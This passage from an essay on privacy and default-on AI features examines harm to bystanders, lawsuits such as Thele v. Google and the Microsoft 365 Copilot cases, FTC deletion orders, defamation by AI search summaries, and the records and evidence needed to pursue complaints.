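Users and bystanders share some risks, such as a leak or a false inference, but the user usually gets the benefit. Solove argues that a high risk may be reasonable if the reward is large, while a smaller one may be unreasonable if it brings no benefit. A company can tell the sister that summaries will save her time, but to justify exposing her brother to a risk, it has to explain why her convenience should be weighed against his privacy.

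One reply is that the risks even out because most people are both bystanders and users, just as drivers put each other at risk but all benefit from driving. This is fair only among people who use such features about equally. A courier who passes 100 doorbell cameras a day carries far more of the risk than someone who owns one, and people who never use AI get nothing in return. Pistilli and Trevelin describe a similar imbalance in medicine, where developers might train a system on the records of public hospitals in poorer areas and then sell it to private clinics for wealthier patients.

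Some bystanders benefit from these features. A patient may get more of the doctor's attention when software takes the notes, and a blind reader benefits when someone else's software describes an image. The reviewer has to check whether each feature benefits bystanders, and shouldn't count a benefit to the user as a benefit to the bystander.

A company can offer its users a bargain, such as a lower price in return for training on what they write. It has no such bargain with bystanders, and users can't accept one for them. The company therefore owes bystanders stricter limits. It should not train on their data, identify them or keep lasting profiles of them unless they themselves agree. Only a reason much stronger than convenience, such as an emergency, justifies an exception.

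Bystanders are also owed protection that doesn't depend on their own effort. A user can reasonably spend a minute in the settings of a product she enjoys, but the refusal gestures and tags in the camera-glasses study would put the work on the people who gain least from the product. The manufacturer and the wearer should do that work instead.

### Whether harmless processing wrongs anyone

Defenders of default-on features have a serious reply. Suppose software summarises the brother's message, shows the summary only to his sister, and deletes every working copy. Nobody at the company reads it, and he never finds out. He seems to have lost nothing, so it is hard to say how anyone has wronged him.

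But people can wrong each other without causing a loss. If a postal worker steams open a letter, reads it, reseals it and forgets it, most people would say he wronged the sender. The comparison is imperfect, because nobody learns anything when software processes a message and then deletes it. The message also belongs partly to the sister, who may read it however she likes. As in the legal test, it matters whether she asked for the summary. A provider that decides on its own to analyse everyone's mail has made a decision that belonged to the sender and the sister, even if it deletes the copies.

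To call a feature harmless is also to make a prediction. A feature that sends one summary in ten million to the wrong person does no harm almost every time it runs, but at a billion summaries a day, it would expose about 100 people's messages. The company can't know in advance whose messages these will be, so it imposes a small risk on everyone whose messages it summarizes. This may be acceptable if the feature is valuable enough, but the company has to make that case and can't claim that the risk is zero.

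The harm may also fall on someone other than the people who supplied the data. Viljoen imagines a woman, Amy, in the first three months of pregnancy. A company could learn this from her fertility app or infer it with 95% certainty from features she shares with other pregnant women. Amy has the same interest in privacy either way. In the second case, the women who supplied the data may be unharmed, so checking only for harm to them would miss any harm to Amy.

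Some processing seems to wrong nobody, such as live captions that disappear from the screen or a spam filter that only blocks junk. In both cases the software keeps nothing, tells nobody anything new, draws no conclusions about the people involved, and does no more than the recipient would expect. A company that calls its feature harmless should be able to show that the feature meets the same conditions. An automatic summary of the brother's message might meet them if the provider can prove the deletion. A model trained on his message could not, because the company keeps what it learned from him and uses it to serve other people.

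## Getting a breach found and put right

The brother can't check whether his sister's email provider deletes its summaries of his messages. If it keeps them, he and his sister may never find out. Someone who suspects a breach can sue, complain to a data protection authority, ask a consumer regulator to investigate, or make the matter public.

| Route | What it requires | Who can use it | What it can bring |
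|---|---|---|---|
| Suit in a US federal court | A concrete injury that the company caused | The injured person | Money, sometimes an order to stop |
| Suit under the GDPR | A breach, some damage, and a link between them | Anyone harmed by the breach | Compensation |
| Data protection complaint | Reasons to suspect a breach | Anyone whose data the company processed | Orders and fines |
| Consumer law | A misleading statement or omission | Mostly regulators, on behalf of customers | Refunds, penalties, sometimes deletion |
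| Public pressure | A feature that people dislike once they notice it | Anyone who can get attention | Withdrawal of the feature |

In Europe, the easiest option is to complain to the data protection authority. Complaining is free and doesn't require an account. The controller must be able to demonstrate that it complied with the GDPR, and the authority can order it to produce records that the complainant could never obtain. But the authority may take years, and any fine goes to the state. In September 2024 the Court of Justice held that an authority doesn't have to impose a fine every time it finds a breach.

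Public pressure usually works faster than a court case. Meta withdrew the Instagram function of Muse Image after three days, though nobody received compensation. Such pressure also depends on people seeing what a feature does, so it is more likely to build over images that spread quickly, such as a picture of a colleague as a pirate, than over a provider quietly keeping summaries.

### *Thele v. Google*

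On November 11, 2025, a Gmail user sued Google in federal court in San Jose, and a second user soon joined the case. They say that Gemini's smart features used to be opt-in, and that around October 10, 2025 Google turned them on by default in Gmail, Chat and Meet. According to them, Gemini could then go through people's emails, attachments, chats and meetings unless those people found the setting and turned it off. Google denies wrongdoing and says the features are optional and have existed for a long time.

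The plaintiffs relied partly on California's wiretap law, which allows $5,000 per violation. Open Class Actions' *Google Gemini Gmail Privacy Class Action* (2026) cites an estimate that the case could cover 130 million US Gmail users. If each had one valid claim, Google would owe $650 billion. No court is likely to award that, but the figure helps explain why companies try so hard to end these cases early.

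In January, Google asked the judge to dismiss the suit, arguing that the plaintiffs did not allege that anyone had accessed their data or that they had suffered harm (Clough, 2026, *Google Moves To Toss Privacy Suit Alleging AI Spying*). US federal courts hear claims only from people with a concrete injury, a requirement called *standing*. In 2021 the Supreme Court applied this requirement in a case against a credit agency that had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The 1,853 people whose reports had gone to a business could claim damages for the error, but the others could not, because the false mark had stayed in the agency's files.

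Judge Noel Wise dismissed the Gemini case on July 7, 2026. The plaintiffs had listed the kinds of financial, medical and employment information that Gemini could have accessed, but not anything it had read. "Plaintiffs have not observed their data being used by Gemini," Wise wrote, giving targeted advertisements and personalised suggestions as examples of what they might have noticed (Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026)). Wise also refused to consider an order against future use, because the plaintiffs could remove the risk "by disabling the feature". Wise did not decide whether Google changed the default or whether that would have been legal.

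The judge gave the plaintiffs 21 days to amend their complaint, and they refiled it. MLex's *Gmail users file amended US claims against Google over Gemini integration* (2026) reported on August 18 that, in the new version, the plaintiffs accuse Google of presenting Gemini as opt-in while secretly turning it on. No ruling had been reported by early December.

Adding detail to a complaint may not be enough to show injury. In a suit against the news company Politico, the plaintiffs amended their complaint to allege that the company had also disclosed their browsing activity, location and device details. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order of Dismissal with Prejudice for Lack of Standing* (2025) found that these additions still showed no concrete injury to privacy, and ended the case permanently.

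The records of what Gemini read are on Google's servers. Plaintiffs can normally demand such records only in *discovery*, when each side has to hand over evidence, and a case dismissed at the outset never reaches that stage. Plaintiffs may therefore need the records to avoid dismissal before they can demand them. Wen, a lawyer whose firm defends companies in such cases, thinks the ruling may be important for the growing number of AI privacy suits.

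Gmail users can sometimes get around this, because a summary at the top of a thread shows that Gemini processed it. A user with a dated screenshot could identify a specific message, though the judge might still ask what harm the summary did. Software that only classifies or indexes mail leaves no such trace. Plaintiffs can also try state courts, which set their own rules on who may sue. California's rules are generally less strict.

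The judge's point about disabling the feature is reasonable for the two plaintiffs, who knew about the setting by the time they sued. It is much less convincing for the millions they wanted to represent, many of whom may not know the setting exists. Disabling the feature also does nothing about messages the software has already read.

### A sender with no switch

The brother can't disable his sister's smart features, so that part of the ruling shouldn't count against him. Each time he writes to her, her provider may process another of his messages. He could stop writing, but in 2015 a California judge refused to require that of people without Yahoo accounts who had emailed Yahoo users and sued the company. Yahoo argued that they had no right to an injunction. The judge thought this argument would put them in an impossible position, because they could be said to have consented to the scanning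 if they kept writing and would no longer face a threat if they stopped.

Daniel Matera, who had no Gmail account, also got past the question of injury in his suit over Google's email scanning. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2016) treated the unlawful interception of private messages as a concrete injury in itself. But everyone knew that Google scanned incoming mail for advertising, so Matera didn't have to show which messages it had read. (The capability test for AI vendors is a separate question.)

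The brother would have a harder time proving his case than the *Thele* plaintiffs. He can't screenshot the summaries because he never sees them, and he doesn't know whether his sister's AI features are on. His best witness is his sister, who may not want to help him sue her email provider. The neighbours and children in the suits Levine describes over Google's Nest cameras have even less evidence, since few of them could name a day when a particular camera scanned them.

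### The Microsoft 365 cases

The Australian case against Microsoft depends on emails that customers already had. On October 27, 2025, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Microsoft over what it told roughly 2.7 million subscribers to its Personal and Family plans after adding Copilot. According to the regulator, Microsoft used two emails and a blog post to tell subscribers with automatic renewal that they had to either accept Copilot at a higher price or cancel.

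Subscribers had a third option, a "Classic" plan that kept their existing features and price and left out Copilot. They learned of it only after selecting "Cancel subscription" in their account and continuing to the next page. The annual Personal plan had gone up from A$109 to A$159, and the Family plan from A$139 to A$179. If all 2.7 million people renewed for a year at the higher prices, Microsoft received between A$108 million and A$135 million extra.

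The regulator found out partly from customers. Some had seen the Classic plan when they started to cancel and reported it, and others had discussed it on Reddit. Nobody needed Microsoft's logs, because comparing its emails with the cancellation page was enough to show that the emails had left out the Classic plan.

Ten days after the regulator sued, Microsoft apologised and emailed subscribers a refund offer (Dudley-Nicholson, *Microsoft offers refunds to 3 million Australians after AI subscription confusion*). Subscribers could stay on their current plan, or switch to Classic and get money back (iTnews, *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle*). The case continued, because the regulator also wants penalties and a declaration that Microsoft broke the law.

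Microsoft admits that the emails and the blog post didn't mention the Classic plan. It argues that new features are "the essence of a subscription software model" and describes Classic as a temporary offer to keep customers who were about to leave. It also points to a support article and another blog post from January 2025 that mentioned the plan. The law firm Maddocks' *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices* (2026) predicts that Microsoft will have difficulty with these arguments, because a court will ask what an ordinary customer would have understood from the emails.

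Any company could use the argument about subscriptions to defend a default-on feature. It has some force, since subscribers do expect software to change. But it doesn't explain why Microsoft told customers about the new price without telling them how to avoid it.

*Peters v Microsoft*, a Federal Court of Australia ruling reported in November 2026, doesn't concern these emails or decide any part of the regulator's case. A man sued over three statements in his own correspondence with a Microsoft relationship manager and customer support about an idea for browser security. The court dismissed his claim because he had no reasonable prospect of showing that Microsoft had misled him (Carolino, 2026, *Federal Court denies Australian Consumer Law claims against Microsoft*). The court's August 2026 judgment against the dating company eHarmony is a better guide to its attitude. It found that eHarmony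 had broken consumer law in its handling of prices, automatic renewal and cancellation (Kuti and Shaw, 2026, *Subscription traps under the spotlight*).

On July 29, 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) announced its own investigation into whether Microsoft's messages before renewal misled customers about their options and the price difference. The CMA has made no finding and plans an update by the end of the year (CMA, *Microsoft*, 2026). An annual Personal plan costs £84.99 with Copilot and £59.99 without it (Stanciuc, *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises*, 2026). The CMA is relying on existing consumer law because new British rules on subscriptions won't apply until spring 2027 (TLT, *CMA launches consumer protection investigation into Microsoft 365 subscriptions*).

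Italy's competition authority had opened a similar case in June. It objects that Microsoft made the more expensive plan the default for anyone who didn't withdraw (Vinciguerra, 2026, *L'Antitrust accende un faro sull'abbonamento a Microsoft 365*).

A refund repays subscribers what they overpaid, but it does not help people who write to a Copilot user, since they bought nothing and Microsoft sent them no misleading email.

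### How much people receive

In the United States, the best-known payments for unwanted listening come from settlements over voice assistants. Apple agreed to pay $95 million to settle claims that Siri had started by mistake and recorded private conversations. Owners could claim up to $20 per device for up to five devices, and payments in early 2026 were reportedly about $8 per device. Google agreed to pay $68 million to settle similar claims about Google Assistant. Both companies denied wrongdoing.

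The Siri settlement covered people who had owned or bought a device. If an iPhone recorded its owner's dinner guest, the guest could not claim for that recording, though she had even less chance than the owner to avoid it.

*Rodriguez v. Google* went to a jury in 2025. About 98 million people had turned off a setting, which was supposed to stop Google from saving their activity, but Google kept collecting data about their use of other companies' apps. The jury awarded $425.7 million, or about $4.30 each before lawyers' fees. The *Order Denying Equitable Relief and Class Decertification* (2026) records that the plaintiffs then asked the judge to make Google stop the collection and delete the data it already had. Judge Richard Seeborg refused, so Google could keep the data. He held that the plaintiffs had not shown future irreparable harm, according to Courthouse News. He also declined to make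 Google hand over its profits.

To get compensation under the GDPR, people must prove that a breach harmed them, but the harm doesn't have to reach any minimum level of seriousness. The EU's Court of Justice held this in a 2023 case about Austria's postal company, which had used statistics to guess people's political leanings. One man was upset at being linked to a party he disliked, though the company had not passed the guess to anyone. A US federal court might well have rejected his claim, as the Supreme Court rejected the claims of people whose files contained false marks that were never shared.

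The Court of Justice went further in September 2025, in a case where a bank had sent a message about a job applicant's salary negotiations to the wrong person. The judges accepted that feelings such as worry or annoyance can count as damage if the person proves that they had those feelings and that the breach caused them.

The awards are small. In November 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested about €100 for a Facebook user who had lost control of his data when strangers collected it from the site. Two months later, the EU's General Court awarded €400 to a man whose internet address the European Commission's website had sent to Meta in the United States. Compensation on this scale won't pay for a lawyer, so it is useful mainly when many people can claim together.

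| Case | Who could receive money | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
| Siri settlement | Device owners | $8 a device |
| *Rodriguez v. Google* | People who had turned the setting off | $4.30 each, before fees |
| Ring refunds, 2024 | Ring customers | $48 each |
| German Facebook case | A user whose data strangers had collected | €100 |
| European Commission website | A visitor to the site | €400 |
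| Microsoft 365 in Australia | Subscribers who switch to Classic | A$40 to A$50 for a full year's difference |

### Orders to delete data and models

Deletion may be worth more than $8 to someone who never wanted to be in a system. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has obtained deletion in several settlements.

The FTC's case against Everalbum concerned a feature that was on by default. Everalbum ran a photo storage app that used face recognition to group pictures of the same person. The company told users that it would not apply face recognition unless they turned it on. According to the FTC, only users in Illinois, Texas, Washington State and the EU had that choice. Everyone else had the feature on until April 2019 and couldn't turn it off. Everalbum had also used faces from users' photos to develop recognition software for business customers. In 2021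 it agreed to delete the face data it had collected without consent, along with the models it had built from users' photos.

In 2023, the FTC accused Ring of letting staff watch customers' private videos and of training software on videos without consent. Ring had to delete models derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully. The FTC later sent about $5.6 million to 117,044 Ring customers, but none to other people their cameras had filmed.

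Deletion can help those people even though they receive no money. When Everalbum deleted a model trained on holiday photos, it also removed what the model had learned from the users' friends. In December 2023 the FTC also settled with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose face recognition had wrongly flagged shoppers as suspected thieves. The company had to delete the shoppers' images and the models made from them, and could not use face recognition for security in its shops for five years. The shoppers didn't have to file a claim or prove that the cameras had scanned them.

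The FTC's deletion orders have limits. The agency chooses its cases, and outsiders can't easily verify that a company has deleted every copy. By the time a company has to delete a model, it may also have earned most of what it was going to earn from it. Even so, these orders are probably the most useful remedy for bystanders in the United States, because they don't depend on bystanders finding out that they were affected.

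### When an AI search summary is false

A person or company misdescribed in an AI search summary has better evidence than most people in this section, because anyone who searches may see the false statement. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google in 2025, alleging that AI Overviews displayed a claim that the state's attorney general was suing the company over deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had sued other solar companies, but not Wolf River. The company says customers cancelled contracts because of the summary, and it is seeking at least $110 million.

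In a US defamation suit, the plaintiff generally has to show that a false statement about them reached someone else, that the defendant was at fault, and that it caused harm. Wolf River can name customers who read the summary, and it can say how much the lost work was worth. Few individuals could do the same. If an employer searches for an applicant, reads something false and doesn't call back, the applicant may never know why.

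Fault is harder to prove because nobody at Google wrote the sentence. A company that leaves a statement up after receiving a correction is in a weaker position than one that didn't know about the error, so it helps to report the mistake immediately. US law protects websites from liability for what other people post, but it is doubtful whether that covers a sentence written by the company's own model.

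A radio host in Georgia lost a comparable suit against OpenAI in 2025. ChatGPT had generated a false claim for a journalist that the host was accused of embezzlement, but the journalist didn't believe it and never published it. In Canada that December, however, the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac lost a concert after somebody acted on an AI Overview that wrongly described him as a sex offender. People in the EU can also ask a company to correct inaccurate personal data without having to prove that they lost any work.

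### Records a company should keep

A company that can't reconstruct what its feature did can't put a breach right, even if it wants to. It should be able to answer these questions:

| Question | Record that answers it |
|---|---|
| When did the feature start, and for whom? | The date, software version, regions and types of account, with the default in each |
| Did this person choose it? | Every change to the setting, with the time and whether the user, an administrator or an update made it |
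| What did people know? | The text of each notice, who received it and when |
| Which items did the feature read? | The time, the feature and an identifier for each item, without the text |
| What happened to the results? | Deletion times for summaries, indexes and backups |
| What went into training? | The sources for each version of the model, and the objections that the company applied |
| Why did the company think it lawful? | A dated assessment from before the launch |

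A record of changes to a setting would settle the main factual dispute in *Thele*, which is whether Google changed people's defaults in October 2025. It would also have shown whether Meta's setting switched back on for some Instagram users after they had opted out.

A log of the messages an AI feature has read can reveal private information even without their text, such as when a brother and sister write to each other. The company should keep the log away from its product and advertising teams and delete it after a fixed period. A month is probably too short, because people tend to discover a default late. A year is easier to defend, and matches the time people usually have to sue under California's wiretap law. Once someone complains, the company has to preserve the relevant entries until the case is over.

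Users should be able to see their own log entries, as Mac owners can with the Apple Intelligence Report. A Gmail user could then check what Gemini had read.

### Evidence a complainant should gather

People who discover an unwanted feature usually turn it off at once, which may destroy their best evidence. Before turning it off, they should take a screenshot of the setting that shows the date, the software version and the account, and save anything the feature has produced, such as a summary, together with the message it came from. Leaving the feature on to collect more evidence is risky in the United States, because the company may say that they knew about it and accepted it.

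They should also keep every notice and bill, even routine ones. The Australian case depends on two emails about a subscription renewal, which many people would have deleted. It is also useful to keep a note of any harm the feature caused, such as A$50 spent, a cancelled contract or a week of worry. The note is more convincing if they write it at the time.

Under the GDPR, anyone can ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, with the same deadline as for an objection. The request should be specific, so the brother could write, "Please tell me whether your AI features have processed messages from this address since October 10, and send me any summaries you still hold." The provider may withhold parts that would reveal his sister's private information. If it replies that it can't tell which messages the feature read, he should attach that reply to his complaint, since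 the authority can ask how the provider knows that it deleted them.

Before he writes, he should ask his sister to photograph the summary above his message, check whether she ever turned the feature on, and look for the provider's email announcing it.
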